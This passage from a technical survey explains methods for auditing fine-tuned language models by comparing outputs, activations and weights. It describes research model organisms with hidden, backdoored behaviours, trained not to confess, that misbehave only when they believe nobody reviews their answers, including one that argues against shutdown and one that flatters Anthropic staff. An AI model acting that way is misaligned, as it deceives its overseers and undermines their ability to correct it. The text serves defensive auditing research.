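| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.80, but it is based on only four data points. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance one time in three. The advertising model's output also changed noticeably. In llama.cpp's tests, the 2-bit version of Llama 3 8B diverged from its 16-bit original by a similar amount, and its top token was different 29% of the time. The post is one researcher's summary of unpublished work, so the claim remains a hypothesis until someone repeats the experiment with many more data sets.

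Outputs can also change while the knowledge behind them remains. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information with adversarial prompts or a small amount of further fine-tuning. An auditor comparing outputs would see that the updated model no longer answers hazardous questions and might conclude that the knowledge is gone. To check, an auditor with access to the weights can briefly fine-tune the updated model on a few related examples and ask the questions again.

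## Comparing the models' internals instead

An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare the weights or the models' internal activations. This can point to the cause of a side effect, or to behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. But in the few direct tests so far, methods that use only outputs have done at least as well at finding what a model learned from fine-tuning.

### Activations and weights

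A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its activations, and the next layer takes that list as input. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model calculates its logits from the last layer's activations. Activations depend on the text, while weights stay fixed once training ends, so an auditor needs test text to compare activations but not to compare weights.

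A token's activations are a list of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. Adding a vector in one of these directions to the activations while a model is writing often shifts the text towards the concept. This technique is called steering.

### The Activation Difference Lens

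The Activation Difference Lens looks for a shift that fine-tuning has added to the activations on all text. Its developers introduced it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Run both models on about 10,000 random passages and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the updated model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
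3. Convert each average difference into a list of related tokens.
4. Steer the updated model with each average difference while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers.

If $h_{n,t}$ and $h'_{n,t}$ are the original and updated models' activations at position $t$ of passage $n$, the average difference over $N$ passages is

$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h'_{n,t} - h_{n,t}\right)$$

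Averaging keeps the shift that is common to all passages and cancels the changes that depend on the passage. Suppose one of the numbers changes by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 on three passages, and another changes by 3.0, −2.8 and −0.2. The average changes are 2.0 and 0. The lens is therefore poorly suited to finding side effects that appear only in certain contexts.

Two methods convert a difference into tokens. The logit lens puts it through the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into logits. Patchscope gives the updated model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "cat → cat" and "blue → blue", followed by a question mark. It replaces the question mark's activations with a scaled-up copy of the difference. The model tends to continue the pattern with words related to the difference. The developers used three sets of word pairs and kept only tokens in the top 100 for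 all three, which removes words that come from the prompt. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful".

The developers tested the lens on 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent that could also question both models up to five times. A grader scored the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, where a score of at least 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the general subject. The agent scored at least 2 for 97% of the models and at least 4 for 60%. An agent without the lens reached these scores for only 12% and 6% of the models, even with 50 questions. But this second agent had only text, so the experiment doesn't show that activations are more informative than token probabilities.

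The signal also depended on the training data being narrow. When the developers mixed documents about a Kansas referendum with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's score fell from 3 to 1.

### Crosscoders

A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, because the directions for different concepts can overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. As in BehaviorBox, it rebuilds each input from a few features out of a large set, but here the inputs are a model's own activations. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

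A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It reads both models' activations, $a$ and $a'$, for the same token and produces one list of feature strengths, $z$, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list with a separate matrix for each model:

$$a \approx zD \qquad a' \approx zD'$$

Row $i$ of $D$ is the vector $d_i$ that feature $i$ adds to the original model's activations, and row $i$ of $D'$ is the corresponding vector $d'_i$ for the updated model. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature more:

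$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d'_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert + \lVert d'_i \rVert}$$

If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, $R_i$ is 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to the updated model. A value near 0.5 means the two models share it.

Crosscoders tend to miss features that exist in only one of the two models, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that training rewards a crosscoder for rebuilding both models' activations, and a shared feature helps with both. Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also wrongly labelled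 more features as exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Their crosscoder found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the pro-China features. These models come from different developers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find a small side effect of fine-tuning.

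A difference autoencoder is a simpler alternative. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $a' - a$, so it doesn't use features on what the models share. However, because its features describe only the change, the auditor has to look elsewhere to see whether the original model already represented a given concept.

### MNEME: predicting side effects from features

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to predict what fine-tuning would damage. Their method, MNEME, trains a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, without using the fine-tuning data. It measures whether each feature has become stronger or weaker in the updated model. A language model describes the features from the text that activates them most, and the descriptions are matched to subjects or harmful behaviours.

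The table compares MNEME's accuracy with random guessing and with GPT-4o's guesses based on the subject of the fine-tuning.

| Change to the model | What the method had to identify | MNEME | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge (three models) | General-knowledge subjects affected | 92% to 98% | Much lower | 47% |
| Training on insecure code | Subjects affected on a harder test, MMLU-Pro | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
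| Training on insecure code | Harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Training on ten examples of absolute obedience | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Training on ordinary instructions | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The three results for harmful behaviour are weaker than they look. With insecure code, all of MNEME's positive answers were correct, and its accuracy equalled the share of true cases it found. This is possible only if every case in the test was a true case. The scores in the last two rows fit the same pattern. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, so these tests don't measure false alarms. The paper also gives two different accuracies for emergent misalignment, 50% in the introduction and 68.2% in the results.

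The first two rows are more useful, because an auditor could use a list of affected subjects to choose test questions. But an auditor who has both models can also run a benchmark on them and see directly which subjects they got worse at. MNEME would be more valuable if it found damage that no benchmark covers, but the experiments on subjects didn't test that. Kassem and colleagues also report that retraining on text that strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the damage. Outputs alone don't identify those features.

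### Keeping the main direction of the weight change

Rank truncation works on the weights. A model's weights form many matrices, and the auditor subtracts the original version of each from the updated one. Singular value decomposition then splits the difference into simple parts:

$$W' - W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part responds to activations along one direction, $v_i$, and adds to the output along another, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect, and the strongest part comes first. Truncation to rank 1 keeps only the first part and adds it to the original weights.

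The stable rank measures how much the first part dominates. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. If the singular values are 4 and 1, the stable rank is 17/16, or about 1.06. If both are 4, it is 2. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports stable ranks between 1 and 2 for most of the matrices in an AuditBench model.

If the strongest part of an AuditBench model's weight change contains its hidden behaviour and the weaker parts contain its training not to confess, truncating the change to its strongest part should make the model admit to the behaviour when asked. One model gives only positive feedback to people at Anthropic. With its full weight change, it gave a bland answer about hedging too much. After truncation, it suggested that it might be too agreeable with users who mentioned certain professional affiliations. According to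 the post, this explanation of the result is unverified, and there is no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two behaviours so neatly.

To test the method, the researchers asked each of the 56 truncated models 15 questions, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses about the behaviour. The success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for those trained on conversations. Truncation can at best undo the concealment training. Even before that training, models taught through conversations confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for those taught through documents.

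AuditBench suits the method because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, truncation to rank 1 led to no correct guesses out of ten, while truncation to rank 2 or 3 led to three. Diff Mining produced tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases, but finding a related token is easier than describing the bias correctly. All of these tests used LoRA fine-tunes, and full fine-tuning changes weights in a different pattern.

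The same decomposition can help monitor a model in use. According to the post *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, the strongest directions of the weight change correspond to fine-tuned behaviours. Its method measures how closely a model's activations line up with those directions and reportedly detects the use of backdoors almost perfectly. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method detects the backdoor only when someone uses it.

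### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on artificial weight changes that are each labelled with a description of what they do. An auditor can then add the adapter to another compatible fine-tuned model and ask the model how it has changed.

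The paper demonstrates the method in two proof-of-concept settings: reporting hidden behaviours and summarizing knowledge learned in fine-tuning. The auditor gets a readable sentence instead of a list of tokens. But the adapter was trained on changes that researchers designed, and an accidental side effect may not resemble any of them. The auditor should therefore treat the model's description as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts.

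### Diff Mining against the lens

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on false facts about baking. The training data ranged from baking documents alone to a mixture with twice as much ordinary web text as baking text. They evaluated both methods with the relevance judge and the GPT-5 agent described earlier.

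Diff Mining produced significantly more relevant tokens and better agent scores at every mixture. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the lens needs a strong signal, whereas Diff Mining can also use small changes among improbable tokens.

The comparison covered one subject and one model size, and it used the logit lens to read the activation differences. The lens's developers had found Patchscope more effective, so a version using Patchscope might have narrowed the gap. Three of Diff Mining's four authors had also worked on the lens, so the result is probably not due to unfamiliarity with it.

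### Contrastive decoding against the lens

Brzozowski and colleagues tested contrastive decoding diffing and the lens on the same 20 pairs of model and subject. They graded both methods the same way, from 1 to 5, and repeated the comparison on the ten models trained on reasoning exercises.

| Measure | Contrastive decoding diffing | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, 20 pairs | Average of at least 4 on 16 pairs | Mean score 2.42 |
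| Reasoning exercises, ten models | Mean score 4.5 | Mean score 1.6 |
| Time per small model (1 to 2 billion parameters) | 17 seconds | 2,906 seconds |
| Time for Qwen3-32B | 91 seconds | 3,787 seconds |
| Storage per pair | Under 0.2 MB | 117 to 490 MB |

According to the paper, decoding won in 19 of 20 cases, and both methods failed in the other, on the largest model's baking facts. But the paper's table of scores also shows a tie on Roman concrete with Qwen3-1.7B, where both methods got 4 in all three gradings, so decoding has 18 clear wins.

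The scoring favoured decoding, because naming only the subject earned a 2, and the lens is designed to recover the general content and format of the training data. The lens's mean of 2.42 is roughly what a method that usually finds the subject would score. Knowing the subject may be enough for an auditor to begin testing for side effects. The results on reasoning exercises are worse for the lens, because it usually failed to identify even the general type of exercise.

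Decoding was about 170 times faster than the lens on the small models and 41 times faster on the largest. Much of the lens's time went to trying about ten steering strengths and having a language model judge each one several times. Trying fewer strengths would save much of that time.

### Truncation against adversarial decoding

Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation on AuditBench without using the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposed both methods, so its researchers had less reason to favour one than the researchers in the two previous comparisons did.

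Perplexity differencing may do even better than truncation. Half of AuditBench's models learned from documents and half from conversations, so truncation's success rates imply an average between about 52% and 68%. An investigator using perplexity differencing averaged 73%, but the set-ups differed. The investigator using truncation could read only the answers to 15 fixed questions. The main example in that post is also a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas the benchmark results given earlier came from a Llama model.

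Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about AuditBench's own tools, which examine only the updated model. The tools that used the model's internals helped mainly with the easier models, and the most effective ones used only text.

### A sparse autoencoder against a language model

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared its text-comparison method with one based on a sparse autoencoder. The two versions under audit wrote answers, a separate model read them, and the autoencoder analysed that separate model's activations. Both methods therefore used only the audited versions' answers, so the paper did not test a comparison of their internals.

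The text-comparison and autoencoder methods produced similarly accurate and interesting hypotheses in all three tests, but at different levels of detail. For the two Gemini versions, the text-comparison method reported that the preview used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables. Only the text-comparison method detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder method was better at detecting financial details, such as encouragement to pursue rapid growth.

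Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user. The paper suggests that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but does not test this.

### How far these comparisons apply

Most of the models in these tests had learned one subject or behaviour from a narrow set of data. The lens's developers warn that such models may not be a realistic proxy for broader fine-tuning. Narrow training makes traces easier to find in both activations and outputs, so it is unclear which kind of method would lose more of its effectiveness on an ordinary fine-tune with thousands of varied tasks. The Diff Mining experiment offers the best evidence because its training data was diluted, but even the most diluted mixture was one-third baking documents.

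Kocher et al. and Brzozowski et al. were also testing their own methods against someone else's. Researchers usually know how to get the best from a method they developed, and they tend to choose tasks that suit it. An independent test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

The results also compare only particular ways of reading a model. Activations contain at least as much information as logits, but the lens discards most of it by averaging over thousands of passages. A better way of reading activations might reverse the results, but an auditor choosing between the two now has more reason to start with the logits.

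### Switching off a suspected cause

Internal comparison is more useful after the auditor has confirmed a side effect and wants to know what produces it. Suppose that in the psychic example, the auditor uses a crosscoder and finds a feature that responds to text about fortune-telling and is stronger in the updated model. The auditor can remove that feature's contribution from the activations and repeat the 400 prompts about physical symptoms. If the share of answers recommending a psychic falls from 5.5% to about 1%, the feature probably contributes to the behaviour. The auditor should also try removing other features of similar strength for comparison, because disrupting a model in almost any way can change its answers.

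Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their features by steering. Changing the strength of the Chinese feature turned Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics on or off, and changing a feature in the model GPT-OSS-20B determined whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. Weakening a feature is the more informative test for an audit, because a feature that produces a behaviour when strengthened may not be what causes that behaviour in normal use.

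The nearest equivalent to switching off a feature, when comparing only outputs, is to retrain the model without the suspect data. Retraining can identify the examples responsible for a side effect, while switching off a feature shows which part of the model's computation matters.

### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

A model that already has a hidden behaviour may need less training to show it openly than one that has to learn it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The auditor trains the updated model and a control on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allows only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. If the updated model learns the behaviour much more readily than the control, it probably had the behaviour already.

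Kane and colleagues measure the result by comparing limited training with full training:

$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a share of the weights}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

They first made five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One omitted obvious safety warnings, and another argued against being shut down. They could not distinguish these models from controls using ten kinds of prompt designed to bring out hidden behaviour. They could do so by training 5% of the weights on 450 examples, even though none of the examples contained the triggering system prompt.

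The method also worked on seven AuditBench models. The original model was the control, and the training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. However, Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly compared with the original.

A test on an ordinary open-weight model is closer to a real audit. Other researchers had needed a large search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code. With 5% of the trainable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the same search had not found in the model.

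The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, but not the trigger. The share of weights also matters. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, even the control learns the behaviour. The best range was 3% to 10% for most of the five Qwen3-8B models, but 15% to 25% for a Gemma model that expressed distress in long conversations. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

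### Access, computation and artefacts

Comparing activations or weights requires the weights of both models, which outside auditors cannot get for most commercial models. Limited-parameter fine-tuning is a partial exception. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could offer this kind of fine-tuning by adapting their existing fine-tuning services, without releasing the weights.

Crosscoders need the most computing resources of these methods. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens to train each one, more than 6,000 times the 30,000 positions that Diff Mining uses by default. Storing 4,096 two-byte activations per token would take 1.6 TB per model, although the software can calculate them as needed instead. A crosscoder with 131,072 features for two models of this size has about 2.1 billion weights of its own. Truncation needs far less computation because it uses no test text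 and only one decomposition per matrix.

Internal methods can also produce misleading results. MNEME's crosscoders accounted for over 95% of the variation in the activations, but a small side effect could be in the rest. Up to 15% of their features were never active. A language model writes the feature descriptions and can get them wrong. A method that examines only one layer may miss a change that is clearer in another. A control fine-tune is as useful here as in output comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this when they searched weights for backdoor triggers.

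The table gives a suggested starting point for each level of access. An auditor with more access should still begin with the methods in the rows above, which require fewer resources.

| Access | Start with | Then consider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from both models | Hypotheses from paired answers, tested on new prompts | An agent that questions both models | Misses rare behaviour |
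| Top-k log-probabilities from both | KL divergence and total variation, with the remainder included | Perplexity differencing, if the API lets the auditor set the opening of an answer | Misses tokens outside both lists |
| Full logits from both | Diff Mining on several kinds of text | Contrastive decoding diffing to recover training content; logit diff amplification for rare behaviour | Finds leads that still need confirming |
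| Weights of both | Rank truncation for LoRA fine-tunes; the Activation Difference Lens for a second opinion | Crosscoders to look for the cause of a confirmed side effect; limited-parameter fine-tuning if the trigger is unknown | Higher cost and more artefacts |
| Weights of the updated model only | Perplexity differencing with an unrelated reference model | Limited-parameter fine-tuning, with other models or behaviours as controls | Cannot attribute a behaviour to the fine-tuning |
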